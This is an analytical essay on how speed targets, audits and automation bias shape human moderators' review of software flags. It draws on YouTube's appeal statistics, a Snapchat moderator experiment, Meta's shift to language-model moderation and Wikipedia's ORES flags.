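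Shared mistakes become more likely if the auditor sees the software's flag. She is open to automation bias too, and she may assume that two opinions in favour of removal, the machine's and the moderator's, are probably right. Suppose she wrongly sides with a share g of false flags. If the moderator confirms a false flag, the auditor now marks an error only in a share 1 − g of cases. If the moderator correctly clears it, the auditor marks that as an error in a share g. The benefit of catching a false flag shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2g, and reading pays when

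a × L × (1 − p) × d × (1 − 2g) > w × t

If the auditor agrees with a quarter of the false flags, the benefit of reading the flagged content halves, and the penalty for an audited error must equal 208 minutes of the moderator's time before reading is worthwhile. If the auditor agrees with half, the moderator gains nothing by reading. If the auditor agrees with more than half, the moderator does better by confirming flags she knows to be false.

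In the extreme case, the auditor agrees with every flag, so a reviewer's quality score equals her confirmation rate. A reviewer who confirms everything scores 100%. If 90% of flags are correct (p = 0.9), a perfect reviewer scores 90% and may lose her job for correctly rejecting the other 10%.

It is uncertain how close real audits come to this. Newton doesn't report whether the Phoenix auditors saw flags. Ahmad describes arrangements in India where moderators only tag a flagged item with the rule it breaks, and quality analysts higher up may then make the final decision, starting from the moderator's answer.

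A platform can avoid the problem by hiding both the flag and the moderator's decision from the auditor. But if the auditor and moderator were trained on the same mistaken rule, they will still agree and both be wrong. The sample is also small. With p = 0.9, an audit of 50 random flagged items contains about five false flags, too few to estimate f for one moderator. Auditors could check more of the doubtful items, or the platform could place items with a known answer in the queue.

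Outsourcing adds a conflict of interest. An auditor employed by the contractor knows that the contractor needs a good score to keep its client. This might have made auditors at Phoenix lenient, though the checks by Facebook's staff were a safeguard. The site missed its target, which suggests that the auditors weren't simply passing everything.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs like this, where workers divide their effort between several tasks and the employer can measure some much better than others. If the tasks compete for the same time, a strong reward for the well-measured task draws effort away from the other. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test results neglects curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

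In their model, the best reward for the measured task depends on

B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The employer then scales the reward down if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. When k × B₂ is larger than B₁, the employer does best to pay no bonus for the measured task. That works only if people do some of the unmeasured task without a reward for it, as Holmström and Milgrom assume.

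In moderation, speed is measured better than accuracy. Software records the length of every decision, while auditors check only a few per cent of decisions and may get some of those wrong. An extra second spent reading one item is a second less for the next, so speed and accuracy compete directly and k is high. Under the model, speed bonuses should therefore be weak, especially for posts that need context. Bonuses make up half or more of some moderators' earnings, which suggests that employers often do the opposite.

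Platforms use the quality score to measure care, and Facebook told its contractors to put that score first. But the score measures agreement, so a strong reward for it can lead moderators to spend effort on winning agreement. Moderators at Phoenix could appeal against an error, which they called "getting the point back", and they had good reason to appeal every time. An auditor whom Newton calls Randy said that some moderators waited for him by his car after work and threatened to beat him up over his rulings. In Barrett's account, disputes with quality reviewers took up moderators' time and attention and made the workplace rancorous. None of that effort went into judging posts, although some of the appeals were presumably justified.

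Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure in separate jobs. A platform could give spam and other clear-cut material to moderators with speed targets, and send quotations, satire and arguments to moderators without them. But sorting the items beforehand is difficult. If the software misclassifies the photographed placard as an ordinary slur, it will send the post to the moderators with speed targets.

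### When haste leads to clearing instead

None of this makes confirmation the cheapest answer everywhere. Consider a moderator who has no time to read and has to choose one answer for a whole queue. Let R be the penalty for an audited wrongful removal and M the penalty for leaving up a real violation. If both buttons take equally long and auditors check both kinds of decision equally often, confirming is cheaper when

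p × M > (1 − p) × R

If the penalties for a wrongful removal and a miss are equal, a hurried moderator should confirm whenever more than half the flags are right. At p = 0.9, she should confirm unless the penalty for a wrongful removal is more than nine times the penalty for a miss. A platform might briefly set penalties that uneven just after removing a famous photograph or a politician's speech. For threats of violence, it would want to penalize misses much more than wrongful removals, and she would then confirm even weak flags.

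Stricter audits make reading more worthwhile if they cover both removals and posts left up. If auditors concentrate on removals, clearing a post can become the safer choice. At p = 0.9 and with equal penalties, this happens once they check removals more than nine times as often as posts left up. Concentrating on posts left up makes confirming the flag even safer, because cleared posts are then more likely to be checked.

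Appeals can also push moderators toward clearing flags, since a user whose post has been removed has a reason to complain. TSPA notes that some platforms also let people who reported a post appeal when a moderator leaves it up. When software flags a post, there is no reporter to appeal, so appeals are more likely to expose wrongful confirmations than wrongful clearances. This gives moderators a reason to clear flags only if successful appeals count against them.

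The requirement to name the right rule also favours clearing, because a removal is wrong if the post broke no rule or if the moderator names the wrong one, while clearing is wrong only if the post broke a rule. Suppose 60% of flags are right and a hurried moderator guesses the correct rule 60% of the time. She would be correct in 36% of cases if she confirmed every flag and in 40% if she cleared every flag. If 90% of flags are right, those figures become 54% and 10%, so confirming is still the better choice despite the extra requirement.

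A quicker "leave up" button matters most where audits are weak. With p = 0.9, a 3% audit rate and equal penalties, confirming reduces the expected penalty by 0.024 × L. If an audited error takes up an hour of the moderator's time, confirming saves her 86 seconds on average, far more than a few clicks take. If an error takes up three minutes, confirming saves her about four seconds, and a removal menu that takes five seconds longer would make clearing the faster choice overall.

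Skipping an item can take less work and carry less risk than confirming or rejecting the flag. The Indian audio moderator who avoided the four-step de-ranking screen did so by skipping items, which probably left no decisions for an auditor to mark wrong.

The mix of items in the queue can also change which decision a hurried moderator defaults to. During Newton's visit to Phoenix, a policy manager named Brad told him that most of what he and his colleagues saw was mild, and that users had often reported photos and videos just because they disliked them. The head of the site was beside Brad as he spoke, which may have coloured his account. If he was right, a moderator who cleared all those reports unread would have made the correct decision most of the time. In a queue of software flags with 90% precision, the same moderator could save time by confirming every flag unread instead.

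## The case that human reviewers still correct the machine

A moderator may still read flagged posts even when she would gain by confirming the flags unread. Defenders of human review expect her to agree with the software most of the time, because most flags are right, but they care about the flags that are wrong. Someone who knows the rules and reads the post can see, for example, that a placard in a photograph condemns the slur written on it. If the moderator catches even half of such mistakes, many people keep posts that the software alone would have taken down.

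Defenders of human review need only claim that moderators improve on the software, not that they are always careful. For every 1,000 flags at 90% precision, the careful reviewer from the earlier example saves 80 harmless posts and wrongly leaves up 45 that break the rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rule, since it may be a good trade for insults but a bad one for threats of violence.

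A reviewer's corrections can also make later flags more accurate. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), a company blog post, describes human review as a check on the software and as necessary for training it.

### Flags that people clear

In the same post, YouTube wrote that its reviewers clear millions of software-flagged videos every quarter. It gave no exact number, but even a low one implies that reviewers disagree with the software a lot. In the last quarter of 2019, software had flagged 5.3 million of the videos that YouTube removed, according to Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). If reviewers cleared two million flagged videos that quarter, the smallest number that "millions" can mean, they would have cleared 27% of the 7.3 million that were either removed or cleared.

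The share in the human queue may have been higher, because software removes some videos without human review. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, a reviewer assesses automated flags unless the video is a copy of one already known to break the rules. Excluding those copies would reduce the 5.3 million but not the two million.

Given these numbers, YouTube's moderators can't have confirmed every flag, though they may have done so routinely for particular rules or on particular teams. YouTube didn't report how many of the clearances were right, and a moderator who clears flags at random would also add to the total. It also didn't describe the reviewers' targets, so we can't conclude from the total that people correct software under a quota as tight as Álvaro's.

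Outsiders can rarely check the other half of the argument, that most flags are right, because platforms keep the relevant data to themselves. The social network Bluesky is an exception because it publishes the labels its moderation service attaches to posts. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, read 1,000 posts that the service had labelled in 2025 and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. This suggests that a working system can be right most of the time and still make many mistakes, though the figure doesn't measure the precision of flags before review, because software and people together produce the labels.

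Singh and colleagues also read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as Bluesky had labelled. Moderators can't correct misses like these unless the software flags them or a user reports them.

### Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat

Published experiments with professional moderators are scarce. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 25 experienced moderators recruited from Snapchat. Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Snap, which owns Snapchat, and a fifth was an intern there. The experiment tested whether explaining a flag makes moderators faster, and also whether it makes them less accurate.

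Each moderator judged 2,400 English text posts, 800 in each of three settings. One setting showed only the post, and another also showed the rule that the post supposedly broke. The third highlighted words in the post and labelled their roles, such as the target of an insult or a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the settings and rotated the blocks of posts among them, so that an easy block couldn't favour one setting.

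In each block, 80% of the posts were hateful and had a correct explanation. Another 10% were hateful but had a wrong explanation, and the last 10% were harmless but had an explanation that made them look like violations. In one harmless post, which resembles the placard, a woman repeated an insult to women as a question and told whoever believed it to shut up. The researchers made the post look like a violation by keeping the tags on the insult and deleting the one that marked her rejection of it.

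Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Showing them the rule made no measurable difference to their speed, while tagging words saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with the tags, 13 didn't change and three slowed down. The three who slowed down had all started with the tagged posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material. Almost half of the moderators said that the posts differed from those they usually reviewed.

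Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts alone. This finding helps the defenders most, because moderators who simply followed the tags would have confirmed many more harmless posts when the tags were false. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. The moderators' training may account for the difference, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

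The hateful posts with wrong explanations are a weaker test because they still broke the rules, so a moderator who trusted the faulty tags would have given the right answer.

The null result doesn't rule out changes too small for the experiment to detect. The 25 moderators each judged 80 harmless posts per setting, which gave 2,000 judgements in each. If they were right about 80% of the time, a pooled comparison would have detected a change of roughly three percentage points. For a single moderator, the change would have had to be about 13 points. A few moderators could therefore have followed the false tags quite often without altering the overall result.

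Calabrese and colleagues plot each moderator's accuracy on the harmless posts but don't give the error rates as numbers. The overall scores still limit what those rates could be. Without explanations, the most accurate moderator was right on 92.13% of the 800 posts, so she made 63 mistakes. Even if she made all of them by confirming harmless posts, she cleared 17 of the 80 harmless posts. Her f, the share of harmless posts she confirmed, could therefore have been anything from 0 to 79%.

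The least accurate moderator scored 73.13%, with 215 mistakes in 800 posts. Only 80 posts were harmless, so at least 135 of those mistakes were hateful posts that the moderator cleared. Someone who confirmed all 800 as hateful without reading them would have scored 90%. This moderator was making independent judgements, but many were wrong by the experiment's standard. That standard came from crowdworkers' labels, which the researchers adapted to Snapchat's policy, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been the crowdworkers'.

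The moderators' accounts suggest they read the posts. In a survey afterwards, 60% said they had used the tags consistently, 32% only when in doubt, and 8% not at all. When the screen showed the rule instead of tags, 80% said they looked at it only when in doubt and 12% said they ignored it. Some complained that the tags were inaccurate, so they had noticed at least some of the planted errors. Moderators also stressed that they still needed to read the post for context.

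Conditions in the experiment were easier than in many workplaces that moderators have described. Calabrese and colleagues set no throughput target and mention no penalty for slow answers. They did tell the moderators that their answers were being timed, which may have hurried them a little, but taking part in a study may also have made them more careful.

The explanations were also better than software could produce at the time. People wrote the correct ones because the best published model scored only about 53% on F1, a standard measure that combines precision with the share of cases found. Moderators might learn to ignore explanations from a model that was wrong so often. If software improved until its explanations were almost always right, moderators might instead stop checking them, but the experiment was too short to test this.

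The Snapchat average of 18.14 seconds per post is close to the 17 to 19 seconds that moderators in India had per item, so such a target doesn't by itself prove that nobody is reading short text posts. But the fastest moderator in the Snapchat experiment averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. A limit of 17 seconds would have forced the slowest to cut her time by more than half. It would also have left little time to watch a video or look up an earlier conversation, neither of which the experiment required.

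### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In March 2020, YouTube began sending many of its reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic. It let software remove more videos without human review rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, although it expected some of the removed videos to be harmless. In the second quarter of 2020, the first full quarter under this arrangement, YouTube removed more videos than in any previous quarter.

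The numbers below are YouTube's own. The 2019 numbers come from Engadget, and the 2020 numbers come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, MyJoyOnline and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The last row covers the quarter that Google's *Transparency Report* showed in March 2025.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appealed | Reinstated | Reinstated, as a share of appeals | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
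|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 4.0 |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% | 6.7 |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 50% | 14.1 |
| Later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% | 7.6 |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both the first and second quarters of 2020, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled in the second. At the first quarter's reinstatement rate, YouTube would have reinstated about 77,000 of the 11.4 million videos it removed in the second quarter. It reinstated about 84,000 more than that.

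The real increase in mistakes was probably larger, because users had less reason to appeal. YouTube mostly stopped giving strikes, the penalties that can lead to a user losing their channel, for videos it removed without review. By September the company was bringing reviewers back, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020).

All this fits the defenders' view that reviewers had been catching false flags before videos were removed. But YouTube also changed what the software removed, which makes the reviewers' effect hard to isolate. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that removals for extremism alone rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Some of the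 84,000 extra reinstatements came from these broader removals and some from the lack of reviewers, but the published totals don't show how many came from each.

YouTube attributed part of the rise in removals to people making more videos at home but declined to say how many more, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*.

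The first quarter of 2020 is also a poor baseline, because reviewers began leaving the offices before it ended and removals were unusually low. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives almost nine million removals for the second quarter of 2019, so the record quarter was only 27% above the same quarter a year earlier. The baseline total is uncertain too, since TheWrap puts it at 5.6 million rather than 6.1 million.

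Facebook also sent moderators home, which reduced enforcement, International Business Times reported. Losing reviewers therefore doesn't always lead to more wrongful removals. The effect depends on whether the platform removes flagged content that no one has reviewed or leaves it up.

The reinstatements are also weak evidence about moderators with speed targets. Google explains that YouTube appeals go to a senior reviewer who didn't make the original decision. That reviewer knows that a user disputes the removal. A moderator working through a queue of flags doesn't have this warning and probably has less time.

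### Mistakes that never reach an appeal

Reinstatements count only a fraction of wrongful removals. Let W be the number of wrongful removals, u the share of them that users appeal, and v the share of those appeals that succeed. Leaving aside videos that reviewers reinstate by mistake,

reinstatements = W × u × v

YouTube's figures for the second quarter of 2020 are compatible with very different rates of wrongful removal, depending on how many wronged users appealed. If one in ten appealed and reviewers recognised the mistake in 80% of those cases, the 161,000 reinstatements would imply about two million wrongful removals, or 18% of the total. If half appealed instead, there would have been about 400,000, or 3.5%.

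Users may decide against an appeal because they assume that nobody will listen or because the video had no viewers and isn't worth the trouble. Others may have abandoned the account or missed the notice or the 30-day deadline. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. If so, the 50% success rate overstates the error rate among all removals, and the true rate for that quarter lies somewhere between 1.4%, the share of removals that YouTube reversed, and 50%. That range is too wide to be much help in judging reviewers.

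The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between the end of 2019 and the later quarter in the table, the success rate of appeals fell from 22% to 15%, while reinstatements per 1,000 removals nearly doubled. The first change looks like an improvement in the original decisions, and the second looks like a decline. But the share of removals that users appealed also rose, from 1.8% to 5.1%. If many of the additional appeals were weak and some were strong, both changes could have happened without any change in how well YouTube reviewed videos.

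Comparisons between quarters also depend on YouTube's record-keeping. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* lists a June 2020 correction to the reinstatement figures for the end of 2019, so the first row of the table uses numbers YouTube later revised. YouTube also cut its count for the third quarter of 2023 from 31,183 reinstatements to 26,483 because of a software bug.

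An appeal can also repeat the original mistake. Google refused to restore Mark's account even after the police had found no crime in his photographs of his son. A table like YouTube's would list a case like his as an unsuccessful appeal, and a reader would have no reason to count it as an error.

Users in the EU can take a dispute further, to an independent body that the Digital Services Act recognises. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It also hears complaints about content that a platform left up, a kind of mistake that uploaders' appeals never reveal.

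More than three-quarters of the centre's decisions between November 2024 and August 2025 went against the platform, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Like the 30% reversal rate for the platforms' own appeals, this figure isn't an error rate for moderators. It includes cases that the centre decided for the user because the platform never sent it the content, and the rest came from people determined enough to seek an outside ruling.

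Appeal figures also leave out the wrongful removals that human reviewers prevent. When a moderator clears a false flag on a video that is still online, the uploader usually doesn't learn of the flag and has nothing to appeal. The millions of videos that YouTube's reviewers cleared each quarter are therefore missing from the table above. To show how much those reviewers contributed, YouTube would have to publish the number of flags they cleared and let someone who hadn't seen their decisions check a sample.

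## The case for taking people out of routine review

Human review of flags helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it adds. The careful reviewer from the earlier example cleared 80 of 100 false flags but also wrongly cleared 45 true ones. Suppose a tighter target makes her confirm more false flags while she still clears 45 true ones. If she confirms more than 55 of the 100 false flags, the platform would make fewer mistakes by removing every flagged item without her review.

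People who want moderators out of routine review can therefore accept most of what critics say about speed targets. If a moderator with 15 seconds per video mostly approves what the software decided, she adds delay and expense but changes few decisions, and she has to watch violent footage to do it. Critics would give her more time, but moderators described these pressures to Newton in 2019 and to UNI Global Union in 2025, so platforms may not ease the targets soon. The alternative is to let a better model decide the routine cases and move people to appeals and to posts like the placard, with enough time to judge them.

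Taking people out of routine review works only if the model does at least as well as hurried moderators on routine cases, and if the platform spends some of the savings on hard cases. There is more evidence about the model's performance than about how platforms spend the savings.

Language models have strengthened the argument. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, explains that older classifiers learn from labelled examples, so a platform that changes a rule has to pay people to relabel data, which can take months. A language model can instead read the written rule alongside each post, so a platform that decided to allow quoted slurs would edit a sentence in its policy. Willner's model, CoPE, returns an answer in under a fifth of a second on one consumer graphics card. He also used his firm's system to build, in about an hour, a filter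 for requests to undress real people.

Willner sells this technology, but he is fairly open about its limits. He hadn't tried the filter on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse there. He also makes his claim only for categories where people can reasonably agree on what a policy means, and says performance across languages is still hard to test.

### How Meta handed over its review requests

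In 2025, Meta began using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was sure they broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Moderators could then concentrate on posts more likely to break the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which the newest models detected fake celebrity accounts better than both the company's existing automation and its human reviewers.

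Meta (2026) made the larger announcement on 19 March 2026, saying that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI wherever the AI consistently beat its current methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. Accenture has supplied some of its moderators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

Meta's strongest early result was in adult sexual solicitation, where the AI caught twice as much violating content as the review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing team had caught. The new systems also work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Meta reserves some decisions for people, including reports to the police.

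The change soon looked faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Its sources were four people familiar with the matter, according to iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta wanted to replace more than 90% of these requests for some types of content by the end of the year. iFeng dates the replacement of the first half to 2026, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. The figure covers only work that would have gone to people, and software already made most removals without them.

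The Financial Times put the savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said that its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people while finding 10% more violations.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

Meta later specified that the 13% applied to mistakes made "when enforcing against violating content", which probably means wrongful removals. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. Models that did better by Meta's percentages would remove 990 violating posts and 87 harmless ones, raising the share of correct removals from 90% to about 92%. That difference would affect many posts on a platform as large as Facebook, but it is smaller than one would expect if the models were reading the posts and the moderators were simply approving whatever was flagged.

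Meta gave these percentages without saying what kinds of posts were in the test, who decided the right answers, or how quickly the moderators had to work. The pace could explain the whole difference. The careful reviewer makes 65 mistakes per 1,000 flags, counting both kinds, so 13% fewer would be about 57. She could match that by catching eight or nine more of the 100 false flags, which a little more time might allow.

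Supporters of automation can reasonably answer that Meta has to choose between the AI and the moderators it actually employs, so if those moderators are hurried, a test against hurried moderators is the relevant one. But that test can't show whether Meta would have done better to slow them down.

The average may also hide large differences between kinds of post. Suppose moderators make mistakes at the same rate on every kind of post, and the AI makes 25% fewer mistakes than they do on four-fifths of posts but 35% more on the remaining fifth. The AI still makes 13% fewer mistakes overall. If that fifth consisted of satire, quoted slurs and posts in less common languages, moderation would have got worse for the people who write them.

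It isn't clear which model produced the result. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. According to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, the figures came from preliminary tests since March. In November, Meta attributed the same two percentages to its "latest tests". New tests may have happened to give the same results, or Meta may have reused the old numbers.

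### When old mistakes become training labels

Meta's language models, like its older classifiers, learned from reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The harm that wrongly upheld flags do in training depends on how common they are for a given kind of post.

Suppose software flags 100 photographs like the one of the placard, and hurried moderators confirm 80 as violations, although none of them breaks the rule. A model trained on these decisions learns that such photographs are usually violations. If it can't distinguish the 20 cleared photographs from the others and always gives the more likely answer, it removes all 100, including the 20 that the moderators correctly cleared.

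Training can also remove mistakes. If the moderators had confirmed only 40 of the 100 photographs, the model would have learned the more common answer and cleared them all. A model trained this way copies a mistake only if most moderators make it. It should therefore cope well with a tired moderator's occasional lapse, but it will cope badly if a speed target, or the flag itself, pushes most moderators towards the same wrong answer.

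The same mistakes can distort a test of the model. Suppose Meta used the decisions of a second group of moderators as the correct answers, and this group was as hurried as the first and also wrongly confirmed 80 of the 100. Two such moderators, judging independently, would disagree about 32 photographs on average. The model, which removes all 100, would disagree with the second group about only 20.

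| Who decides | Mistakes under the platform's rule | Mistakes according to the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried moderators | 80 | 32 |
| Model trained on their decisions | 100 | 20 |

In this test, the model makes 37.5% fewer mistakes than people, although it is wrong about every photograph. Meta's real test was probably better. Meta says that before deploying a model it compares the model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", who may have fewer of the bad habits common among reviewers working the queue. But it hasn't linked the 13% to that comparison, and experienced reviewers can also make the same mistakes as one another.

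The problem can compound if the platform also trains the next model on removals that the current one made alone. Moderators no longer see the photographs, so the new data lacks the 20 correct decisions that might have corrected the model. Appeals correct some of the labels. If one user in ten appeals and reviewers restore eight of the ten photographs, 92 of the 100 still have the wrong label. A model trained on all 100 would repeat the mistake, while one trained only on the ten appeals would learn that such photographs are usually harmless.

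Much therefore depends on how heavily Meta weights the appeal decisions in its training data. Meta can't rely on them alone, because uploaders don't appeal when a violation stays up.

Another solution is a model that reads the rule, as Willner's does. If the policy lets people quote a slur to condemn it, the model could clear the placard even if moderators had usually removed such posts. But someone still has to label the posts used to test the model, and Willner himself complains that most public benchmarks don't disclose the labellers' instructions.

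We can't tell from Meta's published figures how much this matters in practice. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, the shares were just over 90% and 87%. The rise on Instagram fits Meta's claim that the new systems make fewer mistakes, though the figures combine removals by people and by software. They also depend on someone judging which removals were correct, so if that person makes the same mistake as the model, the wrong removal is counted as correct.

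Meta's estimates of how much violating content users see have a similar weakness, because they can change even when what people post does not. Meta credits language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. But according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), better training for reviewers and changes to how they worked made nudity on Instagram appear to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in a single quarter. Meta also planned to use AI in the measurement from its next reports, so the AI may have changed both the amount of nudity and how Meta counted it.

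A platform could measure the training effect directly by training one copy of a model on ordinary queue decisions and another on the same posts, relabelled by people who had plenty of time and couldn't see the flag. It would then compare the two copies on new posts judged by a separate group with just as much time.

### Complaints from inside Meta

Some of Meta's employees think the company is moving too quickly. One insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts or hid them from other users, and that Meta had too little oversight for such a fast rollout. According to heise online, employees also complained that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance. Meta denied this.

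*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises further complaints that the Guardian published on 25 November 2026. Employees said that the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts it should have left alone. They described "skeleton teams" trying to moderate what was left. One employee had repeatedly tried to reach other teams about a problem and found that those teams no longer existed.

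Meta replied by repeating the two percentages and pointing out that users can appeal. It also denied that political affiliation affects how it enforces its rules.

The employees' accounts don't establish how often the AI is wrong. People inside a company hear about the cases that go badly, and colleagues' layoffs may have led them to judge the software more harshly. But Meta's average doesn't disprove their accounts, since a system can improve overall while getting worse in Amharic or at recognising satire. Publishing the results by language and type of violation would do much to settle the question.

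The Oversight Board, the body Meta created to review its content decisions, had asked for something close to that eight months earlier. A week after the March announcement, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) urged Meta in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They thought the plan could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They wanted regular audits of the models' actual performance, with people helping to retrain the models.

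The most damaging complaint the employees made to The Guardian is that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. They said that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help with a complicated case. Supporters of automation can tolerate more mistakes in routine decisions if a person with time to think will fix them on appeal. If Meta has also cut back on the people who handle complicated cases, it has adopted the cheaper part of their proposal, automating routine decisions, without the careful human appeals that make the extra mistakes tolerable.

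Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. For removed posts, it says only that users can still appeal. According to Ekonomichna Pravda, people usually decide appeals now, and EU law doesn't allow platforms to leave them entirely to software. Outside the EU, the woman with the placard would have neither that legal protection nor a promise in Meta's announcement that a person will decide her appeal.

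### Whether harder cases get more time

Taking the easy cases away should make human review more worthwhile. If software removes the obvious violations and clears the obviously harmless posts, the remaining flags might be right only about half the time. A moderator who confirmed all of them unread would then get a quality score of only about 50%, and her confirmation rate would stand out more because more of the flags would be false. But clearing only the harmless posts, as Meta did in 2025, has the opposite effect, because a larger share of the remaining flags are right.

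The remaining cases also take longer. If 80 of every 100 items in a queue are easy and take ten seconds each, and the other 20 take 90 seconds each, a moderator needs 26 seconds per item on average. The time she saves on the easy items offsets the extra time she spends on the hard ones.

| Items left for people | Easy | Hard | Seconds needed per item | Total time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 26 | 43 minutes |
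| 50 | 30 | 20 | 42 | 35 minutes |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 15 minutes |

If software handles half of the items, all of them easy, the platform saves only 19% of its moderators' time. If the employer then halves the staff, the remaining moderators have an average of 26 seconds for each item, but the items left to them need an average of 42. The target is unchanged but much harder to meet without guessing. In the last row, software also decides ten of the hard cases, and keeping the old target would give moderators less than a third of the time they need.

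Meta plans to cut back on vendors and strengthen its specialised in-house team, which points towards fewer people with more expertise. The same seems to be happening to people who label training data. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that companies increasingly replace basic labellers with specialists, and that Meta ended a contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work.

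Specialists may well be better at recognising a medical photograph or a slur quoted in order to condemn it, but they also need time to look. Meta did not say in its December 2025 or March 2026 plans how many difficult decisions each person would have to make in an hour.

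## Whether the flag and the form of the question change the decision

A platform that keeps human reviewers has to decide what to show them. A moderator might see only the post, or she might also see a flag, a highlighted word or an explanation. The platform also decides how much work it takes to disagree with the software, from a single click to filling out a form with reasons. If the critics are right about automation bias, a moderator who sees the flag should remove more harmless posts than she would without it.

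The obvious test is to give reviewers the same items with and without the flag. Platforms rarely publish such tests, so most of the evidence comes from Wikipedia volunteers, crowdworkers and a company that checks AI-generated adverts.

### Near-identical edits on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other users undo, or revert, bad edits, many of them working from a page that lists recent changes. A tool called RCFilters puts a coloured dot beside any edit that a machine-learning system, ORES, scores as likely to be damaging. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker measured the effects of these dots on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020 in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2021). Halfaker had helped develop ORES, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia paid for part of the research.

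The researchers used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary cut-off. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would not have isolated the flag's effect, because flagged edits are worse on average. ORES gives every edit a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the edit is damaging, and the dot appears only above a fixed threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are of nearly the same quality, but only those above it get a dot. If the share of edits that people revert jumps at the threshold, the dot is the most likely cause.

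The researchers kept only edits within 0.03 of a threshold and fitted this model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α₁ × (s − c) + τ × F + α₂ × (s − c) × F + α_w

P is the probability that someone other than the writer reverts the edit within 48 hours, s is the edit's score and c is the threshold. F is 1 if the edit has a flag and 0 if it doesn't. The α₁ term accounts for edits with higher scores being a little worse, α₂ lets that slope change above the threshold, and α_w accounts for differences between language editions. After these adjustments, τ is the remaining jump at the threshold.

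RCFilters has three grades of warning. "Maybe damaging" flags most bad edits but also many good ones, while "very likely damaging" flags fewer bad edits but is usually right.

| Flag | Reverted, just below the threshold | Reverted, just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

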